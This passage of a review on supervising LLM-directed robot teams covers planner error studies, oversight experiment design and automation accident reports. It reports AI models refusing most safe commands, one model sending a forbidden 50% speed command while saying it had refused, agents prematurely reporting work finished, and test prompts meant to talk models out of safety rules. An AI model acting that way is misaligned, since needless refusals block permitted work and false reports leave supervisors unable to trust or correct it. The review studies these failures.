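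Seven volunteers who had never controlled a robot each gave two orders, one to each arm. They approved all 14 plans, and the arms did what they wanted. The mean workload score was 14.95 out of 100. Participants took an average of 198 seconds to reach an approved plan, whereas an expert who entered the coordinates by hand took 300. Erdogan and colleagues say that the expert's time is only a rough reference. It comes from three runs by one person on three parts he chose himself, so we can't conclude from it that the LLM made planning a third faster.

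The result of 14 good plans out of 14 also doesn't show that people check plans well, because the researchers planted no wrong plans and there may have been no mistakes to catch. They also relied on participants to say whether each plan matched what they had intended. A participant who misread the list would have counted a bad plan as a good one, unless the mistake became obvious when the arms moved.

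In a larger test without these volunteers, the same planner got the full list right 82.4% of the time. At that rate, two or three of 14 plans should be wrong, and the chance that all 14 are right is about 7% (0.824¹⁴). The volunteers may have been lucky or given easier orders, or they may have been less strict than the researchers who scored the larger test. Erdogan and colleagues call the experiment with volunteers a pilot, and it shows that beginners can use the interface. To test oversight, it would have needed to give some volunteers one of the planner's wrong lists.

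### Why low workload and high trust prove little

Workload falls and trust rises when software does its job reliably, but also when the supervisor stops checking its work and misses its mistakes. Low workload and high trust scores are therefore expected both from a careful supervisor with a good system and from a careless supervisor with a poor one.

In a hypothetical experiment, two supervisors each review 40 flood plans, eight of which the researchers have deliberately made wrong. The first supervisor confirms every plan after three seconds. She finishes in two minutes, finds the work easy and says that she trusts the orchestrator. The second spends 20 seconds on each plan, or more than 13 minutes in total. She rejects seven of the eight wrong plans and, by mistake, two of the 32 good ones. She is more tired and trusts the system less. The first supervisor scores better on speed, workload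 and trust, but she approved all eight wrong plans, which the researchers can tell only because they planted the errors.

They need to count the wrongly rejected plans as well. A supervisor who rejects everything catches every mistake, but no drone ever takes off.

Workload is still worth measuring. A supervisor who is always busy can't check plans properly, however conscientious she is, so a system that frees some of her time at least makes checking possible. Trust is also worth measuring if researchers compare it with how often the software is right. If a supervisor believes the planner is correct 99% of the time when the true figure is 82%, she trusts it too much, but researchers who looked only at her trust score would count it as a success.

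Choosing how often to plant mistakes is difficult. If they are as frequent as in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants may become suspicious and check more than they would at work. If they are as rare as in a good system, each participant sees very few. For example, if one plan in 50 is wrong and each supervisor reviews 100 plans, each has two mistakes to catch. Estimating the catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 planted mistakes, and therefore about 50 supervisors, or more if some people are consistently better at catching mistakes than others. That is nearly three times as many people as Chen and colleagues recruited and seven times as many as Erdogan and colleagues had. A design that would need fewer people is to give most participants frequent mistakes and a smaller group rare ones, then use the difference between the groups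 to estimate how much suspicion raised the catch rate.

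## Tests of generative models as planners for robots

Researchers should choose which mistakes to plant, and how often, based on the mistakes that models really make. A supervisor whose planner fails on one order in five, usually with an error message, gets plenty of practice at dealing with failure. If the planner instead fails on one order in 200, with a plan that looks like all the others, a supervisor who gives 20 orders a shift will get a bad plan about once every ten shifts and may not recognise it.

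A more accurate planner can therefore lead to more mistakes reaching the robots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner gets 20% of orders wrong and the supervisor, who expects mistakes, misses a fifth of them. Four in every 100 orders then go ahead with a mistake. If a new version gets only 5% wrong but she now misses nine mistakes in ten, 4.5 in every 100 do. Once the planner gets fewer than 4% of orders wrong, fewer mistakes reach the robots than with the first version, even if she catches none.

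### Misread orders, missing objects and unstable plans

Models misread vague orders much more often than precise ones. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) tests a planner in which LLMs divide up an order and a conventional solver works out the steps. The planner succeeded on 95% of compound tasks, 84% of complex tasks and 60% of vague ones. On vague tasks, it beat the previous best system by 15 percentage points.

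A model can misinterpret an order and still produce a plan that passes a format check. In a simulation by Tuzov and colleagues, an operator asked for robots to form a column, one behind another, and the model planned it correctly. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the model's plan put the robots side by side. The format check accepted the plan, and the robots lined up that way. Other errors are obvious. In the same study, 34 of 259 failed responses from locally run models were so garbled that the software could not read them, so no robot could act on them.

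Models also make plans that rely on things that aren't there. *HEAL* (2025) tried to provoke this by changing the instructions or the scene for a simulated household robot, for instance by removing an object that the task needed or mentioning one that did not exist. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) found that ordinary LLM planners did well on valid navigation orders but remained vulnerable to ambiguous orders and references to things that did not exist. A model can also assume that the robot has an ability it lacks. Li and colleagues give the example of "pick up the bread", which may be impossible for the robot in question. These mistakes often become apparent when the robot fails to find or reach an object, but by then it has wasted time.

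The same instruction can also produce a good plan on one attempt and a bad one on the next. In a user study with a real robot, reported in *SHRIMP* (2026), six participants said that similar prompts had led to different plans. One participant succeeded on the first trial and then failed twice with what they described as the same prompts. Setting a commercial model's randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) attributes this partly to providers processing requests in batches and making updates without notice.

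Tuzov and colleagues gave models 44 orders, five times each. One large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, passed 201 of its 220 attempts and got every order right at least once, so all 19 failures were on orders that it got right on other attempts. A supervisor who rehearses an order the day before a flood can't assume that she will get the same plan during the flood. The pass rates may also overstate how well the models did, because for one of the 44 orders the check covered which robots moved and how many destinations they had, but not whether these were the destinations requested.

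### Too much caution

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether LLM orchestrators would follow five safety rules while directing a humanoid robot. The robot had to stop if its camera disconnected, stop if a person came within half a metre, move at no more than 30% of full speed if a person was within one metre, sit down when its battery fell below 15%, and stay inside its workspace.

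A script gave 100 commands per session while simulated sensor readings changed. Some commands were attempts to talk the model out of the rules, such as "ignore the slow speed and just move there". Each of four models ran five sessions with the full conversation in memory and five with only the latest messages and a summary. The test did not include robot teams or real supervisors.

| Model | Rule violations in five sessions, full memory | Rule violations in five sessions, short memory | Other problems per session, full memory → short memory |
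|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 40.6 → 22.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 30.8 → 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 78.6 → 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 156 | 51 | close to 100 in both |

The "other problems" are needless refusals and failures to check the sensors. Shortening the memory reduced them in all three commercial models, but it nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations. That model's five full-memory sessions also varied widely, with 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations, so an engineer who ran only three sessions could have seen none and concluded that the model was safe.

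The models with few violations were often too cautious. In each session, the right response to 17 of the commands was to move at no more than 30% speed. With full memory, Gemini did this for an average of 1.8 of these commands per session and refused most of the others. Claude did it 13 to 15 times in two sessions and never in the other three. GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing for up to eight commands in a row after the camera came back. In a later simulation, a larger Qwen model broke no rules but refused 62% of commands.

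*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) found the same tendency in a test with 230 robot commands. The LLMs authorised none of the unsafe commands, but they held back too many safe ones to be practical to deploy, according to the paper. Simpler rule-based checks authorised 26–39% of the unsafe commands.

The supervisor can at least see when the model refuses an order. But if most refusals are needless, she may start rephrasing orders until the model accepts them. She could then easily do the same the one time it refuses for a good reason, such as a live cable in the water. Nobody in these tests could have formed that habit, so this is a guess about how people would react.

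Bajrami and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should enforce fixed limits. This is sensible, since the commercial models typically took about four to six seconds to handle a command. But it also means that the benchmark tests LLMs on a job they shouldn't have. The reason to use an LLM is to handle rules that no sensor can check, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first, and Bajrami and colleagues haven't tested those yet.

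### Hazards left out of the report

An omitted hazard is harder for the supervisor to notice than a refusal, because nothing appears on her screen. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow question makes models leave out dangers they would otherwise mention. He wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung.

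The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time he asked for all significant findings. When he asked instead for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models had the same text both times, so an inability to recognise the danger can't explain the difference.

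Shin also tried three larger models on 24 cases. When the task was narrow, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the danger in at most 9% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but many of its responses were empty, and only nine usable comparisons remained for the ordinary nodule request. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more likely to mention a danger.

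In another version of the test, Shin told the models to mention nothing but the nodule, so it is fair to say they were only following instructions there. The ordinary request contained no such ban, and a radiologist who noticed a collapsing lung would be expected to mention it.

None of these cases involved a robot. The closest were 36 driving scenarios, in which Shin asked only about the vehicle ahead. The four models from the main test still mentioned another hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58–97% of cases. Such hazards are more striking than a finding in a scan report, which may be why the models left them out less often. The study is also a preprint by a single author, who used language models to grade the answers.

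Longer answers seemed more likely to mention the danger. Answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned it, while answers to the open question averaged 1,770 characters. This is a concern for robot teams because the drone prototype by Merritt and colleagues gives the supervisor a short summary after every command. If she asks only whether anyone is on the school roof, a correct answer could leave out the power line lying in the water below.

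A second model can help by checking the reports. Shin had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare GPT-4o-mini's reports with the original cases, and it restored the missing danger in all 24. It also raised false alarms in three of 24 harmless cases. At that rate, the supervisor would have to look into about 25 false alarms in a search that produced 200 summaries. The checking model would also need the drone's pictures, because it can't detect a power line from a summary that doesn't mention one.

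### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are small or at least about a year old, which matters because the field moves fast. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2. The models directed one to three simulated robots through missions, such as sorting and delivery, that took 10 to 90 successful actions. They received descriptions of the scene and did not have to interpret images or control motors.

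In tests without deliberately introduced problems, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 73.5% of 34 single-robot missions and 74.3% of 35 multi-robot missions. It evidently had more trouble resuming suspended tasks, of which it completed only 12 of 21, than coordinating several robots. In the flood, a drone with this problem might leave the school to look at a car park and never return.

Smaller models can run on a computer at the scene, so they could keep working if a flood cut the network. Bernat and colleagues trained one, Qwen3-4B, specifically for these missions. It completed 67.6% of the single-robot missions but only 11.4% of the multi-robot ones. Testing such a model on one drone would therefore give a city a very misleading idea of how well it would manage twelve.

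Even if one mission in four fails, a supervisor watching individual actions may see too few mistakes to stay alert. If a mission takes 40 actions and any mistake ruins it, a 74% success rate per mission corresponds to about 99.3% per action, or well over 100 good actions for each bad one. This estimate is rough because models can recover from some mistakes. Many failures also looked undramatic. In more than 60% of them, the model either wrote a reply when it should have acted or stopped making progress. Some of those replies were premature reports that the work was finished, which a supervisor could easily take for success.

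Newer models aren't always better. In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on some evacuation tasks. In a simulated fire, Gemini 2.5 Flash directed people to important documents instead of the exit in 32% of trials.

### One mistake, twelve robots

In a team, it also matters whether the robots make their mistakes separately or together. If each of the twelve robots plans for itself and errs independently in 1% of missions, the chance that none errs is 0.99¹², or 88.6%, so at least one errs in about 11% of missions. The chance that all twelve err together is 0.01¹², which is effectively zero. If they instead share one planner that errs in 1% of missions, all twelve err together in those missions, which is called a common-mode failure, and none errs in the rest.

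In both cases, an average of 0.12 robots err per mission, and errors affect fewer missions with the shared planner. But when the shared planner errs, all twelve robots go wrong in the same way, so none can cover for the others, and their agreement makes the mistake look like a sound plan. If only one robot goes wrong, the other eleven can cover for it, and it may stand out on the map because it is doing something different.

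Sharing a planner also weakens double-checking. If two drones inspect the same building and each has an independent 1% chance of missing someone, both miss that person once in 10,000 inspections. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss that person once in 100.

Real teams will fall somewhere between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten copies of the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The published figures fit a standard formula:

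effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.68. With twelve copies the result is still about 1.4, so adding robots that run the same model would provide hardly any extra checking. However, robots in different streets receive different pictures, so their errors should be less alike than those of forecasters answering the same question.

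Buying models from several companies protects less against shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have predicted counts as an error for all three. Even so, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) is right to recommend measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting suppliers.

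*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways groups of software agents fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The paper distinguishes this from "conformity bias", in which agents persuade one another to accept a mistake. In the flood, for example, drone 3 might wrongly report an empty street and the other drones might accept its report. Using different models wouldn't necessarily prevent this, but having each drone record its finding before it receives the others' might.

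Shared data can mislead a whole team too, whatever models it uses. In *IndoorR2X* (2026), a simulated team received information from sensors around a building. The robots travelled further but succeeded as often as before when the sensors missed something, but their success rate fell significantly when the sensors supplied false information. A shared flood map that wrongly marks the river road as dry could likewise do more harm than one that leaves the road blank.

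### Robots that talk in plain language

Li and colleagues expect natural language to make communication between robots more intuitive and flexible than fixed message formats allow. It could also help the supervisor. If one drone tells another "The nursing home is empty, so I'm skipping it", anyone in the control room who knows that people are still inside can object. Few people could do that if the same decision were sent as a number in a data packet.

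This only works if somebody has time to read the messages. If twelve robots each send one 20-word message a minute, the supervisor must read 240 words a minute, about as fast as most adults read. The robots' models have a similar problem. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which conversation without a central coordinator worked poorly once the team grew beyond a few robots, apparently because the dialogue reached the limit on how much text the models could process.

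Ordinary words are also ambiguous. Reid and colleagues imagine one agent reporting that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. Another agent takes this to mean "repaired" and tells the public to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. In the flood search, "the road is clear" could mean that nobody is stranded there or that a vehicle can get through. A supervisor reading their messages might not notice that two robots had understood the phrase differently. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents that communicate only with one another could gradually develop a language that people can't follow.

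A more serious risk is that a clear message is false. Bajrami and colleagues logged a case in which a person stood 0.6 metres from the robot and the script ordered it forward at 50% speed, above the 30% limit. GPT-4o-mini checked the sensors and sent the movement command at 50%, but wrote in its reply that it had rejected the order. Anyone who relied on the reply would have believed that the robot was standing still. Bajrami and colleagues report that this pattern recurred across sessions, but not how often.

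Software can expose this kind of mismatch by showing the commands the robots received next to their messages. A false reason is harder to expose. A drone might report that it skipped a street because its battery was low, and the log might show that it was, even though the model would have skipped the street anyway. To check this, researchers could rerun the mission with a full battery, much as engineers can test the tracking condition by changing one fact at a time. If the drone still skips the street, the low battery was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

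## Accident and incident reports

After an accident, investigators compare the machine's records with what the people in charge could see, and work out which of several possible causes explains the outcome. The four cases below are evidence about human supervision of automation. Nobody has shown that generative AI caused any of them, and the first three happened before engineers used large language models to direct machines. Only the last involves a large fleet. Its robotaxis (driverless taxis) are not a robot team in the full sense, because each carries its own passengers and has little to coordinate with the others.

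### The Patriot missile batteries, 2003

A Patriot battery combines a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the aircraft and missiles that the software has identified. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were too broad for the threat from Iraq.

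The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide how to respond. They sent the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about who else was flying nearby.

The inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including the classification criteria, the failed identification and the battery's isolation. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

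Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Its task force described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in this war, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

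In the Tornado case, a person in the loop followed wrong advice. That looks like automation bias, but the Patriot crew were less able to check the advice than the students in Skitka's experiments, who had a gauge they knew to be accurate. The crew's only independent check was the identification signal, and it failed in a way that seemed to confirm the software's mistake. Making them press another button before firing would have helped only if it had given them more time or new information.

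### Asiana Flight 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit the sea wall in front of its runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The plane had an autothrottle, which adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed. The pilot was too high on the approach and selected an autopilot mode that made the engines speed up for a climb. He then pulled the thrust back to idle by hand, and the combination put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode in which it no longer controlled the speed.

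The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation of the crash as *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilot believed the autothrottle would keep the plane from flying too slowly. He was experienced but new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The instruments showed both the falling speed and the autothrottle's "hold" mode.

At 500 feet, about 35 seconds before impact, the speed was roughly right but the engines were idling. The crew realised at around 200 feet that they were too low and too slow. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The crew didn't try to climb away until the plane was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so.

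The NTSB listed the crew's mistakes first: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the speed control, failed to watch the speed and gave up the landing too late. It also listed the automation's complexity, its poor explanation in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, and fatigue. Asiana's policy encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB recommended more manual flying.

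That recommendation fits Bainbridge's argument about skill, though this pilot had flown the 777 so little that he may never have developed the skill on that aircraft. The case better supports her warning about people who don't know which tasks the computer is handling. The flood supervisor who assumes that the orchestrator is handling care homes is in a similar position, but her screen may have no equivalent of the speed display.

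### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and after each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing.

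The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car braking hard at false alarms. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

The woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, got no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. She could have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but she was looking at her phone, as she had for about a third of the trip. She looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

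The NTSB gave the Uber operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two people to one the autumn before the crash. Managers could have seen from camera recordings that operators were using their phones, but they rarely looked at them.

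Uber's one-second delay was reasonable only if the operator was watching. The company designed the system to rely on her attention but did little to make sure she was watching.

### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends a request for confirmation to remote assistance staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. However, a spike in requests created a backlog, which left some cars standing at junctions until staff answered.

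Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. Between noon and 11 pm, these cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer and couldn't go on unaided. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the figure includes more than cars waiting at dark signals. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, most crossings there would have gone smoothly.

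Waymo's remote staff don't monitor the cars continuously. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond when a car sends a question, and the car can use or reject their advice. Someone answering a question about one junction would not necessarily have known that hundreds of other cars were waiting too. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about unlit traffic lights, which suggests that it had nothing similar in place that evening.

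San Francisco's emergency dispatchers knew where Waymo cars were in the way but had trouble reaching anyone who could move them. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it probably on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

This case allowed much more time than the other three. The utility told Smart Cities Dive (2025) that the outage became significant at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later. Waymo says requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, and it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. But an hour was a long time for people stuck behind a stopped car. Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and it arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo blocked its way. A fire crew had trouble getting past another one. The city received most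 of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, presumably because the cars that were already stuck stayed where they were.

Waymo's timeline may start too late. The filing describes no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. That car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal, such as the fire engines, but it was still an early sign that the cars could obstruct an emergency response.

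No investigator had both the access and the independence of the NTSB. Waymo had the data and a reason to present it favourably. The city had records of its own calls, but it kept them to send help, not to study robotaxis. SFMTA accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Outside experts mostly had videos and Waymo's statements.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the most convincing diagnosis. In Fortune, he attributed the disruption to an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car that stopped and requested help was apparently working as designed, but the company could not help so many at once. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

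In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested how the delays could have grown longer than a staff shortage alone would explain. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such cases, staff may have to free the car at the front before an answer can help the one behind it. A system that treats every car as independent could send the answers in the wrong order. Smith offered this as speculation, and Waymo has not published the data that would test it.

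### How the requests outran the staff

The size of the problem is easier to see with invented numbers. The staff needed to answer every request promptly is at least:

staff = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Suppose a city has 600 robotaxis that each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 18,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep five people busy. If a blackout raises the rate to ten requests an hour, the same cars need 50 people. The number of cars hasn't changed, so a company that plans its staffing by fleet size alone would not see this coming. (A fan-out figure measured on a normal day would mislead it in the same way.)

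Now suppose the company has ten people on duty, twice as many as it normally needs. During the blackout, they can answer 1,200 requests an hour, or two for each car, so a car gets an answer every half hour on average. It drives for about six minutes before it sends another request, then waits about 24 minutes for the answer. Once the backlog has built up, about 480 of the 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

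Real numbers would differ, partly because an answer may take longer when the junction is jammed. If each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the company needs 100 people. This estimate also leaves out phone calls from police and fire crews, which presumably increase at the same time.

A margin that covers ordinary variation doesn't protect against an event that makes every car request the same help at once. Like a common-mode failure, such an event removes the benefit of having many machines that rarely need help at the same time. This could happen in the flood search with only twelve robots. If an engineer instructs each robot to request approval before entering deep water, the supervisor will get occasional requests on a dry day and a dozen at once when the river rises.

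### A safety check that became the bottleneck

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The checks were meant to keep a car from crossing at the wrong moment. In this outage, which was larger and affected a larger fleet, they left cars in the way of an ambulance.

The company responded by giving the cars more autonomy. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. The Patriot task force had recommended the opposite, more control for the operators. Both could be right, because the risks were different. Few of the aircraft that Patriot crews saw in 2003 were hostile, and a missile can't be called back, so it was worth taking more time over each shot. A car at a dark junction follows a rule that every driver is supposed to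 know, and it blocks the road while it waits, so there is less reason for it to ask for help.

Whether the confirmation check was worth keeping depends on how often staff told a car not to go when it would otherwise have gone. If they did so once in 20 requests, removing the check could cause crashes, but if they did so once in 100,000, the check mostly caused delay. Waymo hasn't published this figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made the streets safer.

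A human answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All the companies Markey questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Waymo's change still relies on human judgement if a person decides when to mark a region. One decision about a district then replaces thousands about single junctions, and the person making it has time to check the utility's outage map and talk to the city, unlike someone answering questions every 30 seconds. But a mistake would affect every car in the district at once. If power returns to half the streets and nobody updates the cars' map, hundreds of cars could have the wrong information about the next light, and their safety would depend on how much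 weight their software gave to the cameras over the map.

More staff would also help, though keeping 50 people on standby for a blackout would be expensive. The company could stop taking passengers when the cars' requests to staff begin to climb, which the new alert should make easier. Smith has argued for several years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Waiting in a live traffic lane would presumably not meet it. If a car can pull over before sending its request, a slow answer mainly inconveniences its passenger. Not every junction has room to pull over, but this approach keeps the human check and greatly reduces the harm when staff are overloaded.

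### What companies have disclosed since

At a conference with the utilities commission in January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. The city still has no access to the detailed reports on where each car stopped and for how long.

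In February, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. The figure doesn't show how many people were on duty during the blackout. At the hypothetical rate of ten requests an hour, 829 cars would have needed 69 people, nearly all the staff on duty worldwide.

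Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but only its event response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A fire crew may therefore have to wait for one of the few people who can clear the road, even when many others are available to answer questions.

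Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can work out how many remote staff it needs. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but wouldn't give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It also declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

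Later stoppages had different triggers. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some in the middle of the road. Police attributed this to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China then suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles. The police explanation is too vague to show whether human helpers played any part.

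In May, Waymo suspended its service in five US cities because its cars kept driving into floodwater. It had already sent a software patch to all 3,791 vehicles, but another car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta less than two weeks later, according to The Next Web. On 4 July, its cars stalled in the crowds around San Francisco's fireworks, although the city had planned for the event and set up a geofence. Some tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and took three or four hours to remove the cars, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The city's mayor then asked the state to make companies prove in tests that their fleets can cope with emergencies and large events.

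The blackout update could not have solved the problem on 4 July, because the lights were working. A patch for one trigger can work as intended and the fleet can still be unable to clear a road when something else goes wrong. This is a reason to test the whole operation, including the tow trucks and the hotline.

According to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026), California's utilities commission let Waymo expand in August, but in November the state's motor vehicle department banned its cars from freeways after some entered a construction closure and others tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Later that month, Waymo paused its Bay Area service during heavy rain, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described cars blocking two flooded roads in San Francisco.

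### What a case can and cannot show

A good case report shows that a particular chain of events is possible. The blackout, for example, showed that a fleet that handles dark traffic signals well can still block a city's streets because of them. The details also give designers specific conditions to test, such as every car sending the same query within ten minutes.

Case reports can't show how often supervisors miss failures, because investigators begin with an accident. If supervisors caught 99 of every 100 failures, each report would still describe somebody who missed one, and the other 99 would usually go unreported.

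The Patriot review is unusual in trying to estimate how many chances for error there were. The task force reckoned that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, given about 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 sorties. With that many chances, even a failure that is extremely unlikely on any one occasion would probably happen eventually. Two shootdowns are therefore not enough to establish that crews usually trusted the software too much, though this doesn't excuse the deaths.

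Accidents that automation prevented are even harder to count. The cars that waited for confirmation may have avoided some collisions at dark junctions, but nobody can identify which collisions those were. San Francisco found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles on the day of the blackout, compared with six the Saturday before. That suggests the blackout had a real effect, but the figures don't show how many incidents there would have been if 829 human drivers had replaced the robotaxis on the same streets.

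Hindsight distorts the reports too. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who weren't. Readers of the Tornado inquiry know from the first line that the symbol on the screen was a friendly jet, so every missing reply and broken link looks like a warning. The crew had a minute to judge the same facts, which were consistent with an attack on them.

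Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that several experts first suspected the cars had lost their cellular connection to remote staff during the blackout. That was a reasonable guess, but Waymo later pointed to the backlog instead.

One way to guard against hindsight is to look for warnings written before the event. Koopman called the San Francisco failure "entirely foreseeable" only after it had happened, but earlier evidence supports his claim. Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. In June 2025, the city's dispatchers had also made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. Waymo could have known that its human support might fail in an emergency, even if it couldn't have predicted the date or the substation.

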